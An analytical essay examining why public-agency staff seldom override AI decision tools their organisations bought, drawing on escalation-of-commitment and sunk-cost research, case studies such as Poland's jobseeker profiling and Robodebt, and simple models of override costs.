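# Why staff stop overriding AI tools after their organisation has bought them

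## What an override is and how buying a tool could suppress it

Public agencies use software to help decide which families to investigate for neglect, which jobseekers get training and how much home care an older person receives. Here, an AI tool is any software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations in individual cases, from machine-learning models to fixed-rule algorithms. In high-stakes work, a member of staff usually makes the final decision, at least formally, and can override the tool. An override is an authorised person's decision to depart from the tool's output in a single case.

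Agencies cite staff's power to override a tool when they defend it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and finds 14 that treat human discretion as the main safeguard. Ten of those 14 concern American risk-assessment tools that had drawn public criticism. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose screening tool predicts whether a child will end up in care within two years, answered critics by pointing out that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, which makes the COMPAS score of a defendant's risk of rearrest, conceded that the score can be wrong and advised agencies to encourage staff to override it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing for much the same reason, that judges keep their discretion.

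Staff who can override a tool may rarely do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices ran a tool that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with different access to help, and advisers could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it, and changed fewer than 4% of its classifications. In Australia, aged-care assessors were promised an override function in early guidance, but the government removed it before the tool went live, Liao reports for Aged Care Guide.

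Overrides are common in some settings. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, according to Green. The narrower question is why staff who doubt a tool and have the authority to overrule it don't do so. One explanation starts with the decision to buy the tool, long before staff use it.

### Who can overrule a case and who can stop the tool

An override settles one case and leaves the tool running. A system-level challenge is an objection to the tool itself, such as a report that it is faulty or a proposal to suspend it. Suppose a benefits officer notices that a tool misreads irregular earnings. If her employer has given her the authority, she can override the tool and correct the claim in front of her. Until someone repairs the tool or switches it off, it will repeat the error in similar claims, and any errors her colleagues miss will stand. She can object to the tool itself, but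 someone more senior decides whether to act.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that an overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". A separate clause requires a stop button or similar way to halt the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the training, authority and support they need. The organisation must also suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk, and report the matter. An overseer may therefore be able to stop the tool, but the organisation that chose it largely decides whether it stays off. For stand-alone high-risk systems, these duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to the law firm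 Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

American federal policy also addresses the agency. OMB, the White House budget office, tells agencies to plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs poorly, and to stop using it if they cannot mitigate the risks. The law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies can waive the minimum practices if they publish the waiver and a justification. So in both systems, the body that adopted the tool has a large part in judging whether it is good enough to keep.

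In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out that the people who work with decision-support software seldom had any part in adopting it, but often remain responsible for the resulting decisions. They built a prototype questionnaire for employers that includes a question about who may halt the tool entirely, and that flags anyone who is responsible for an area but has no authority to change it. They warn of a "responsibility vacuum", in which managers, developers, auditors and caseworkers each handle part of the process and nobody can say who answers for a particular decision.

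### How a purchase ties an organisation down

An agency buying a tool typically goes through a business case, a pilot, a contract, integration with existing software, a go-live date and, some years later, a renewal. Agencies merge or skip some of these stages, but dropping the tool tends to get harder as they proceed.

The business case sets expected benefits against expected costs. The organisation has spent little at this point, but a sponsor has endorsed a forecast, which often includes savings in staff time. If a decision is forecast to take ten minutes with the tool instead of thirty, 1,000 decisions would free about 333 hours, and the organisation may cut posts or raise caseloads as a result. The staffing plan then in effect depends on staff not going through every case as thoroughly as before, because doing so would eliminate the whole saving.

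A pilot is the cheapest place to discover that the forecast was wrong, provided the organisation is still willing to hear it. Poland's labour ministry tried its tool in 24 employment offices in the summer of 2013 and had settled the final version by December, three months before parliament passed the law introducing the profiles. By the time legislators voted, the ministry had a working product and a wider reform that relied on it. (The ministry developed the tool itself, so "buying" has to include commissioning and building.)

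Signing a contract legally commits the organisation to fees for a fixed term and perhaps a penalty for leaving early. The tool is then connected to the case-management system, the software in which staff open, record and close cases. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, reports that new systems often change staff tasks and responsibilities. After integration, dropping the tool means rebuilding the workflow, moving data and perhaps rehiring people. A manager deciding whether to keep the tool should count these switching costs but ignore the money already spent, which is a sunk cost because no present choice can recover it.

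An organisation may decide whether workers can override a tool well before they start using it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the Australian government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the aged-care override, and that the change took effect on 1 November 2025.

When a tool goes live, the choice to buy it becomes public, and people's reputations become tied to it. Promoting AI adoption is now part of some officials' jobs. An American fact sheet from April 2025 describes agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. An official in that role has something to lose when a tool fails, though weeding out bad tools early could also help them do the job.

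Renewal is the natural time to ask whether the tool has paid for itself, but the figures may be missing. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that Britain's benefits department put the direct savings from a machine-learning model at less than £5m over three years. The savings came from about 7,000 requests for advance payments that the model flagged and staff then reviewed and rejected. The department did not say whether the savings exceeded what it had spent on the model.

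### The proposed chain from purchase to silence

According to this explanation, managers who approve a tool become committed to it. Their commitment shapes the rules and targets they set and how they react to bad news. These rules and reactions make challenging the tool harder or riskier, so staff do it less. Managers take the drop in challenges as proof that the tool works, which makes the next renewal easier.

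The evidence for the first step comes from settings quite different from a welfare office. People responsible for an investment that is going badly tend to persist with it, which researchers call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) summarises the research on this pattern in investment decisions, which extends to finance, marketing and information systems.

A committed manager may mind even a single override, although it corrects only one case and is not a complaint about the purchase. There are two plausible reasons. Careful checking reduces the promised time saving, and somebody can count the overrides and report the total to senior managers. A tool that staff overrule in a third of cases looks like a bad purchase, whether or not the staff are right.

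There is direct evidence that managers' rules and targets discourage checking, but much less evidence of why managers set them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Those managers had not chosen the tool. Their caution could have come from senior officials' commitment to the tool being passed down the hierarchy, but it could equally have come from an ordinary bureaucratic reluctance to stand out. Managers' motives are also unclear in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices. Targets there put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Managers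 under pressure to cut spending might have set such targets for any system, old or new.

Australia's aged-care dispute is a partial example of the last step, treating a lack of challenges as proof that a tool works. HelloCare (2026) reports that the government has cited the low rate of formal reviews as evidence. Reviews could be rare because mistakes are rare, or because people do not know how to ask for one or expect nothing from it. A formal review differs from a staff override, so the example does not show that managers make the same inference about their own workers.

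Staff could also stop overriding a tool for reasons unrelated to its purchase. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would occur whoever bought the tool. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated on such cognitive limits, and identifies four kinds of contextual factor in the Polish case: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Commitment to a purchase could work through policy and organisation. Professionalism and technology would matter even in an office that had received its tool for free. A study could separate commitment from the other causes by comparing offices with the same tool and the same error rate, and checking whether there are fewer overrides where the people who approved the purchase are still in charge.

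### Why the override rate alone proves little

The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that staff depart from. A low rate alone does not show whether the tool is accurate or staff are rubber-stamping its outputs, because the rate counts good and bad overrides together and leaves out the errors that staff let through. A corrective override replaces a wrong output with a right decision.

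Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and its tool errs in 100 of them. Staff override 30 outputs. Twenty of these overrides are corrective and the other 10 replace a right output with a wrong one, so 100 − 20 + 10 = 90 errors remain. Now suppose staff still override 30 outputs, but the tool errs in only 10 cases.

| | Tool errs in 100 cases | Tool errs in 10 cases |
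|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Corrective overrides | 20 | 10 at most |
| Right outputs replaced with wrong decisions | 10 | 20 at least |
| Errors if staff had accepted everything | 100 | 10 |
| Errors after overrides | 90 | 20 at least |

The override rate was 3% with both tools. With the weaker tool, staff overrode too little, catching only a fifth of the errors, though they corrected slightly more answers than they spoiled. With the better tool, they overrode too much. Even if they caught all 10 of its errors, at least 20 of their overrides spoiled a right answer, so the office ended up with at least twice as many mistakes as the tool would have made alone. Overrides reduce errors only when more of them correct a wrong output than spoil a right one. Where a tool has more than two possible outputs, as in Poland, an override can also replace one wrong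 answer with another, which raises the override rate without changing the number of errors.

To fill in such a table, an agency has to check the outputs that staff accepted as well as those they changed. In the 100-error case, 80 of the 90 remaining mistakes are among the 970 outputs that staff accepted.

Overrides vary in quality. Green concludes that people mostly override algorithms badly, and cites judges who raised detention rates by overriding recommendations to release defendants. But he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes a study which found that human oversight made people more willing to use an automated recommendation but could lower accuracy. People also tended to make smaller adjustments to recommendations with larger errors. Getting staff to override more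 often would therefore be a poor goal in itself.

Override counts can also be misleading. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Polish advisers worked around their tool without openly correcting it, so the official figure understated their disagreement. Some tools produce a score without a recommendation. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Caseworkers who disregard a score are using their judgement, but this may never be recorded as an override.

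### Simple tools and newer AI

Many of the documented cases involve software that few engineers would now call AI. Poland's tool added up points from a 24-question form by a fixed formula, and Robodebt compared two sets of income records. One could fairly object that such cases are weak evidence about systems built on large language models, which generate text. Welfare agencies have begun to adopt these systems. *Scribe and prejudice?*, a Global Government Forum article on social work, reports that 85 local authorities in Britain were using the same AI transcription tool in one recent year.

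How far the older cases apply to language models depends on the step in the chain. Contracts, staffing plans and targets constrain an office in much the same way whatever the software does, and a caseworker whose manager has banned overrides cannot override a language model either. But errors are harder to spot in a language model's output, because readers can't tell from a fluent case summary what it has left out, whereas anyone with the formula can recalculate a points score by hand.

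Newer systems still need human correction. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on child-welfare work and found that the models failed to detect the case trajectories that call for a trained social worker's discretion, which is where practitioners would most want help. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. Corrections are also becoming harder to measure, because a social worker who rewrites two sentences of a machine-drafted note has departed from the tool's output, but an agency that counts only formal overrides would not record the change.

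## Why buyers keep backing a failing purchase, and whether users follow

The proposed chain of causes starts with the people who approved the purchase. A manager who keeps defending an AI tool despite evidence against it has a motive to discourage overrides. Most research on this persistence consists of experiments with imaginary investments and case studies of software projects, and it mainly concerns people who made the original choice themselves. Caseworkers seldom choose their tools, and there is much less evidence on whether people become attached to something that somebody else bought.

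### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

Research on escalation of commitment goes back to an experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. Participants imagined being a senior finance executive at a company whose income was falling. Some of them chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would receive an extra $10m. The others read that someone else had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results. Half the participants learned that the chosen line had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and half learned the opposite. They then had $20m to divide between the two lines.

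Staw's participants gave far more of the $20m to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves. Someone who cares only about future returns should divide the money the same way regardless of who made the first decision. The usual interpretation is self-justification, since investing again lets people put off admitting that the first $10m was a mistake.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the scenario in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than the original. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing better, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of a public record of replications, lists that study as a failed replication and a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as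 mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. Doubts about the effect long predate these studies. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested people in the condition where Staw had found the effect, in which their own earlier choice had turned out badly. Some cut the funding of the division they had chosen, others split the money about evenly, and there was no escalation overall.

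Staw asked the participants who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues dropped this step from the Polish study because explaining a choice also makes people remember it better, which would have confounded the comparison. But public buyers usually do justify their choice in writing, in a business case. If writing down the reasons strengthens people's commitment to a decision, the Polish result may understate how attached these buyers become. A simple test would be to run the scenario with and without the written justification.

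It is also unclear whether people escalate only those decisions they are personally responsible for. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary. *Vicarious entrapment*, a paper on how people respond to other people's sunk costs, cites several earlier experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. These findings are compatible, so a manager who inherits a tool might still defend it, though probably less than the person who bought it.

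Responsibility can also affect how people interpret new evidence. In two experiments by Schultze et al. (2012), participants who had started a course of action judged later information in a way that favoured reinvesting, and this bias explained part of their extra investment. In an agency, the later information would include staff overrides. A manager who approved the tool could attribute a high override rate to poor training and a low one to the tool's accuracy, so that neither counted against the purchase. This is an extrapolation from laboratory results, but researchers could test it by showing the same override figures to managers who had approved a tool and managers who had not.

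### Other reasons to keep going

Self-justification only affects people who have a past choice to defend, but other motives for persisting could also affect people who had nothing to do with the purchase.

One reason buyers keep backing a failing purchase is that many people will take a poor gamble if it offers a chance of getting back to zero. Suppose an agency has spent £5m on a tool that has saved it £2m. If it stops now, it has lost £3m. If it spends another £1m, it has a one-in-ten chance of saving a further £4m and breaking even. The expected return on that £1m is only £0.4m, but spending it is the only option under which the loss might disappear. A new manager who takes over the same budget faces the same temptation.

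Buyers may keep funding a project because it is nearly finished, which can be mistaken for a sunk cost effect. If a project has used £9m of a £10m budget and the finished system will be worth £3m, the agency should spend the last £1m, even though the project as a whole will lose £7m. Some early experiments did not separate the two explanations, because the projects that had received more money were also closer to completion. The desire to finish should weaken once a tool is in use, unless the supplier can keep promising an upgrade that will fix its problems.

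Concern for reputation can also keep buyers committed, depending on who is watching. Keil and Mähring (2010), in *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?*, describe the FBI's attempt to replace its paper files with a networked system for tracking cases. In March 2004 the bureau's director told a congressional subcommittee that the FBI had corrected the project's problems and that he expected the last piece by summer. The following January a consultant reported that the software was so incomplete and badly designed that agents could not realistically have used it. The FBI cancelled the project after spending $170m. Outsiders cannot tell whether the director was protecting his reputation or believed what he had been told, but after testifying he had more to lose by changing his mind.

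The right remedy depends on which of these motives is at work. Self-justification should fade when the person who approved the tool moves on. Loss framing should last as long as the accounts show a loss that someone hopes to recover. Concern for reputation should grow with each public statement in the tool's favour, and a successor who has repeated those statements could share it.

### How a software project escalates

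Keil and Mähring cite earlier studies in which more than 40% of IT projects overran on cost and schedule, and another 25% were cancelled or produced something nobody used. These figures measure how often projects get into trouble, not how often managers keep backing failing ones. A project can overrun and still be worth finishing, and managers may have stopped some of the cancelled projects promptly.

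Their detailed case shows more about the process. In the 1990s a mid-sized European bank, which they call EuroBank, set out to replace an ageing system for payments and transfers. The project first drifted because the people involved could not agree on what kind of system they were building. Managers then replaced the project manager and asked for better reports, but they did not revisit the disagreement about what the project was for, and costs kept rising.

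By the time people openly doubted the project, its backers had become good at explaining its past troubles. IT experts told the steering committee that the uncertainties were now lower than ever and that each alternative was riskier. They also produced new arguments for why the bank needed the system. The committee members voted one by one, and all chose to continue. The projected cost eventually passed three times the approved budget. The pattern ended when an incoming chief executive pressed for cuts to IT spending, which led the IT director to propose scrapping the project. The new chief executive instead stopped work for a month, removed every non-essential feature and changed how the bank ran the project, and the bank ended up with a reliable system.

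The case makes it more believable that buyers keep backing a failing purchase, because it shows experienced people with real money at stake doing something like what Staw described. It cannot show how common the pattern is, since Keil and Mähring deliberately collected projects that had escalated. The system was also still being built, whereas an AI tool in daily use produces new evidence of how well it works each time someone uses it. Its backers should therefore find failure harder to explain away, provided that staff record the errors they find.

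### When persistence is sensible

EuroBank's project eventually succeeded, which suggests that persisting with a troubled project is not always a mistake. Early results from a new system are often bad for temporary reasons, such as staff still learning to use it and the supplier still fixing faults.

A small calculation shows how much patience that justifies. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 70% chance that a new tool is good. A good tool has a bad quarter 40% of the time and a bad tool has one 80% of the time, independently of earlier quarters. After one bad quarter, the probability that the tool is good is

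(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 54%.

After two bad quarters in a row it is 37%, and after four it is 13%. A manager who keeps the tool after the first bad quarter may simply be reasoning well. One who keeps it after the fourth probably has some other motive, unless dropping the tool would cost a great deal.

CUHK Business School's *Why do we like to cling to failing plans?* describes research by Jessica Kwong and Kin-fai Wong that takes this defence further. They argue that people learn to follow plans that tolerate some failure along the way, and that escalation can be a by-product of getting better at planning. They ran three computer simulations, each with 15,000 virtual participants making 1,000 decisions apiece. Tolerance of short-term failure rose as the participants became more able to coordinate decisions, and fell as that ability declined in old age. This matches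 earlier research in people, which found that escalation peaks in adulthood. The simulations show that sensible learning could produce escalation, but not that it does so in any particular office.

Reputation can also make persistence rational, though only for the manager. If her next job depends on a reputation for good judgement, she may gain by refusing to admit that she bought the wrong tool, even though this harms the agency and the people it serves. Because she is not making an error of reasoning, a course on the sunk cost fallacy would not change her behaviour.

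The defence from learning is vulnerable here because it depends on bad news reaching the manager. In the calculation above, she revises her opinion because she sees each bad quarter. If staff have stopped overriding the tool or reporting its errors, a bad quarter may look like a good one, and she could keep a poor tool for years while reasoning correctly from the figures she has.

### Whether a higher price leads to more use

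Staw's participants decided how much more to invest, whereas a caseworker decides how far to rely on a tool her employer has already bought. A separate group of experiments tests whether people use something more when it has cost more.

In the best-known field experiment on sunk costs, published in 1985, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer randomly gave people buying theatre season tickets a discount of $7, $2 or nothing. Those who received a discount went to fewer plays. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) points out that a higher price may instead have raised attendance by leading people to expect better plays. It also reviews later field trials, which mostly found no such effect. A higher price did not lead households to use water purification or mosquito nets more, or raise attendance at extra tutorials. One exception was a study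 of schools in poor areas of Ecuador, which found higher attendance where pupils had to pay for their uniforms.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest why discounts might be a poor test. In the standard economic account, a person chooses the amount of use *t* that maximises f(t) − p − c(t), where f(t) is the benefit, p the price and c(t) the time and trouble involved. The price is the same for any *t*, so it doesn't affect the choice. But if people judge the benefit minus the price against a target, and a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases, the price matters only when it pushes them below the target.

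Suppose each hour at the gym is worth $6 to a member, and each further hour is harder to fit in, so that the sixth takes $6 worth of trouble and the tenth takes $10. A member who ignores sunk costs goes for six hours whatever the fee. One who wants at least to break even on the fee, and for whom losses count double, also goes for six hours if the fee is $36 or less. At a fee of $60, the same member goes for ten hours, which is just enough to break even. At $72 or more, the member goes for 12 hours, because another hour would be more trouble than it is worth even with losses counted double. Raising the fee from $36 to $60 therefore adds four hours, but cutting it from $36 to nothing has no effect.

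The researchers then ran an experiment that included both gains and losses. Online participants bought a ticket to a paid task, counting zeros in a sequence, at a randomly assigned price of $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. They knew the possible prices beforehand, so they could not infer the task's quality from the price they were given. Among 1,806 participants, a $2 increase in price lengthened the average session of about 14 minutes by 1.1 minutes. This effect was very small, at 0.09 standard deviations, and fell just short of conventional statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.054), though it was significant in versions with further controls. The theory had also predicted that losses would matter more than gains, but the experiment gave no clear sign of this.

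Their second experiment used time as the sunk cost. A browser extension set the wait before YouTube users could skip an advertisement to 0, 5 or 10 seconds, across 11,328 videos. The longer wait did not make people watch more of the video overall, and the share who left before it started was 5.2 percentage points higher with a 10-second wait than with none. Caseworkers usually cannot leave their employer's software in this way, although the Polish advisers who worked around their profiling tool found a partial substitute.

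People may find it harder to give up something they worked for than something they spent a small sum on. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had online participants count letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. Those who earned it could then unexpectedly swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. There was no reason to refuse, but 23% of the 268 participants did. To account for people's tendency to keep whatever they already own, the researchers gave 197 others the worse ticket without making them work for it, and only 7% kept it. The 16-point difference is the best estimate of the effect of effort.

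Other experiments have found the opposite. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite work by Negrini and others in which people who had paid more at the start were less committed afterwards. According to Białek and colleagues, the same participants showed the ordinary sunk cost effect when they answered hypothetical questions. This is a reason to discount studies that only ask people what they would do, which include much of the research on other people's costs.

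### When someone else has paid

Employees do not automatically support a system because their employer has bought it. Keil and Mähring report that employees at the airline Qantas argued as early as 2004 that a new system for managing aircraft parts would add to their workload. The mechanics' union urged them not to help introduce it, and the company cancelled the system in 2008 after spending $40m.

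Some evidence nevertheless suggests that people take other people's costs into account, which is known as the interpersonal sunk cost effect. Quartz's *Sunk costs make us feel chained to other people's bad decisions too* describes a series of studies by Christopher Olivola of Carnegie Mellon University. Participants said they would be more likely to keep watching a boring film in a hotel if their travelling companion had paid for it, and to keep playing tennis with a painful elbow if a relative had bought the club membership. The effect did not require a close relationship, as people said they would keep eating a cake that was too rich for them if the person serving it had gone to great expense to get it from a distant bakery, even when they knew nothing else about that person.

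These choices are hypothetical, and in each one the person who paid is identifiable. Eating the cake could be ordinary politeness. Olivola suggests that a company may persist with a dead-end idea because a previous leader committed great resources to it. That case is closer to that of an AI tool, but it concerns people who have the power to drop the idea.

*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments that measured what people did. In the first, participants were more likely to persist with a task after putting in effort themselves, even though the researchers had removed waste as a reason to continue. In the second, they persisted more when a partner had put in the effort, which is the closest laboratory parallel to a worker using a tool that a colleague spent months introducing. They also persisted more when they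 believed that their partner could see their decision. The researchers had not predicted this last result, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but it fits the idea that users worry about how a refusal will look.

Even if the interpersonal effect is real, it does not fit overrides well. Leaving the cake on the plate wastes all of it, whereas overriding one output wastes almost nothing because the tool is still used for the next case. A worker who felt bound by a colleague's investment would have more reason to avoid challenging the tool as a whole, since suspending it would waste that investment. On this reasoning, the effect should show up more in what staff say about a tool at meetings than in what they do with individual cases.

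### Paid advice

For single decisions, the more relevant experiments are on advice. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked students to estimate the dates of events in American history. They then saw another participant's estimate and could revise their own. The measure was the weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

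A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the student adopted it completely. On average, the advisers knew no more than the students, so a weight of about 0.5 would usually have been best.

In the first study, students could decline the advice, and 56% chose to buy it when it cost $4. People who pay for advice may be those who want it most, so in the second study everyone received the advice and had no choice about the $4 taken from their earnings. In the third, the experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether students who asked for advice had to pay for it. The price was $1 for one group and $2 for the other.

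| | Weight given to free advice | Weight given to paid advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: students chose whether to buy, $4 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Study 2: everyone received the advice, $4 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Study 3: coin toss, $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Study 3: coin toss, $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

If a student in the second study first guessed 1950 and the adviser said 1970, the average weights imply a final answer of about 1958 with free advice and 1962 with paid advice. This study is the most relevant to an agency because the students did not choose the advice. But unlike caseworkers, whose employer buys the software, the students paid for the advice themselves.

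In the third study, students who won the coin toss got their advice free, yet they gave it a weight of 0.47 when its price would have been $2 and 0.38 when it would have been $1. If that difference is real, it cannot be a sunk cost effect, since none of these students had spent anything. They might have taken the higher price as a sign of quality, and staff who know that a tool cost millions could do the same. But the groups had only 13 and 21 students, and the difference was not significant at the usual level. The students who were prepared to risk $2 may also have already been keener on advice. Gino found that students' ratings of the advice's accuracy did not predict how much they used it, which also counts against the idea that they took price as a sign of quality.

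All these figures need more caution than usual. In 2023 an investigation at Harvard Business School, where Gino later worked, concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. The 2008 paper, which dates from her time at Carnegie Mellon, was not one of the four, but she was its sole author, so no co-author can vouch for the data. Two earlier studies by other teams, which she cites, also found that people used advice more when they had paid for it in advance. However, the advisers in those studies were experts, so the fee may have suggested that the advice was good. The effect is plausible, but the cleanest evidence for it comes from a paper that few people would now accept without an independent replication.

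### Paying for an algorithm's advice

*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at the University of Osaka on how people pay for and rely on algorithmic advice. In the first, 311 students forecast share prices 30 days ahead, then stated the most they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, for advice from one of three sources: a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or other students. A computer drew a random price for each question. If it was no higher than the student's limit, the student paid that price and saw the advice. Students had a reason to state their true limit, because it determined whether they bought the advice but didn't affect the price.

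Students offered the algorithm's advice were willing to pay an average of 4.97 points for it, compared with 4.21 for the analysts' advice and 3.02 for other students'. Yet the algorithm's advice was the least accurate of the three. Students who bought it improved their forecasts by an average of 0.07 points, compared with 0.50 without it. After paying for the advice, they were about 3 points worse off per question.

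In the first experiment, students who had been willing to pay more for advice did not rely on it detectably more, whether it came from the algorithm or the analysts. On average, students who saw the advice moved about 80% of the way towards it.

The second experiment, with 201 participants, had a different result. Over 20 rounds with detailed feedback, people who were willing to pay more for the algorithm's advice relied on it more, but there was no such link for the analysts' advice. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither isolates a sunk cost. People who offer a high price for advice presumably think well of it, and would probably have followed it just as closely if it had been free. A better test would compare people who were willing to pay the same maximum but happened to draw different prices. Their opinion of the advice should be the same on average, so any difference in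 reliance would come from what they had paid.

The Osaka experiments may reveal more about buyers than about users. Participants in the second experiment saw after every round what the algorithm's advice had cost and what it had gained them. Their offers for the advice fell by only about 0.04 points a round, or less than one point over the whole session, and they were still overpaying at the end. They raised their offers when the advice had made their forecasts more accurate, largely regardless of whether the improvement had covered the price. Public agencies get slower and vaguer feedback. Britain's benefits department, for example, gave a figure for what its fraud model had saved without saying whether this exceeded the cost. Some agencies may therefore keep a poor tool because they have never compared its benefits with its price, even if they feel no need to justify having bought it.

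### How much could reach staff through psychology alone

None of these experiments observed salaried staff using a tool their employer had bought. Any estimate of the effect on overrides must therefore rely on results from people who spent their own money or effort, and it depends heavily on which experiment it draws on.

This rough estimate of the range assumes that a tool makes 100 errors, of which staff would normally catch 50. It also assumes that their readiness to override follows a bell curve across cases, and that they override whenever it passes a certain point. A drop in readiness of 0.09 standard deviations, the size of the price effect in the online ticket experiment, would reduce the number caught from 50 to about 46. A drop of about 0.74 standard deviations, which corresponds to the gap between the earned and free lottery tickets in the experiment by Ronayne and colleagues,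 would reduce it to about 23. Reducing it to five would take a drop of more than 1.6 standard deviations.

The lower figure seems the better guide to the effect of the purchase price, and even that may be too high, because staff did not pay for the tool. Effort had the larger effect, and staff do put effort into learning a new system. But a caseworker with 15 years' experience has put far more effort into developing her own judgement than into a two-day course on the software. If people favour whatever they have worked for, she should be readier to override the tool than a recruit who has never done the job without it. This tendency could therefore increase overrides in an office full of experienced staff.

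On this evidence, attachment to a tool somebody else bought could account for some missing overrides, but it is unlikely to explain an office where staff doubt the tool and still correct almost nothing. The finding that people persist when a partner can see their decisions is more promising. Many agencies log each override under the worker's name and let managers read the log, so a worker may hold back because she expects her manager to be attached to the tool, even if she is not.

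## How rules, targets and screens make each override costly

Managers who are committed to a tool can require a written reason for every override or hold overrides against staff at appraisal. Even a caseworker who thinks the tool is poor will then overrule it less often. It is harder to show that organisations adopt such rules because they bought or built the tool, since tight budgets and a wish for consistent decisions would lead to many of the same rules.

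### Where the costs come from

The benefits officer whose tool misreads irregular earnings may be able to accept its output with one click on a button the software has already highlighted. To override it, she may have to open another screen, type a justification and wait for a supervisor's approval. If she has ten minutes for each case and the justification takes five, she has to take the time from another claimant or her own evening.

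Overriding the tool can also harm a staff member later. If her manager sets a target for how often staff should agree with the tool, every override counts against her, even when she is right. She may also be blamed more for a wrong override than for accepting a wrong output. The log records her name beside each override, so an auditor who finds an overpayment can trace it to her. If she accepts a wrong output, she has done what the system recommended, and probably nobody will look at the case again.

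These arrangements can all have a legitimate purpose. Written reasons help developers find faults in the tool and help supervisors notice careless or prejudiced overrides. Sign-off makes favouritism harder, and time limits keep backlogs down. Such a rule is therefore weak evidence that the manager who made it was protecting a purchase. Better evidence would be a rule tightened soon after the purchase, or an internal document basing a target on the savings promised in the business case.

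### How personal costs change the decision

A small calculation shows how much these costs could matter. All the numbers are invented. A right override gains the client 10 points and a wrong one loses the client 10, while accepting the output counts as zero. The worker believes with probability *q* that the tool is wrong. If she cares only about the client, overriding is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

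which is positive when *q* is above 0.5. She overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right.

Now suppose that every override costs her 2 points of effort, and that a wrong override also brings 8 points of blame. She faces no blame for accepting a wrong output. Overriding is now worth

10q − 10(1 − q) − 2 − 8(1 − q) = 28q − 20,

which is positive only when *q* is above 20/28, or about 0.71. A worker who is two-thirds sure that the tool is wrong will let its output stand.

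If she faces the same 8 points of blame for accepting a wrong output, accepting costs her 8q on average. She then overrides when 28q − 20 > −8q, which means when *q* is above 20/36, or about 0.56. In general, she overrides when

q > (G + e + b) ÷ (2G + a + b),

where G is the gain or loss to the client, e the cost of making any override, b the blame for a wrong override and a the blame for a wrong acceptance.

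| Personal costs | She overrides when *q* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Effort of 2 | 0.60 |
| Effort of 2, blame of 8 for a wrong override | 0.71 |
| Effort of 2, blame of 8 for either mistake | 0.56 |
| Penalty of 10 for every override, right or wrong | 1.00 |

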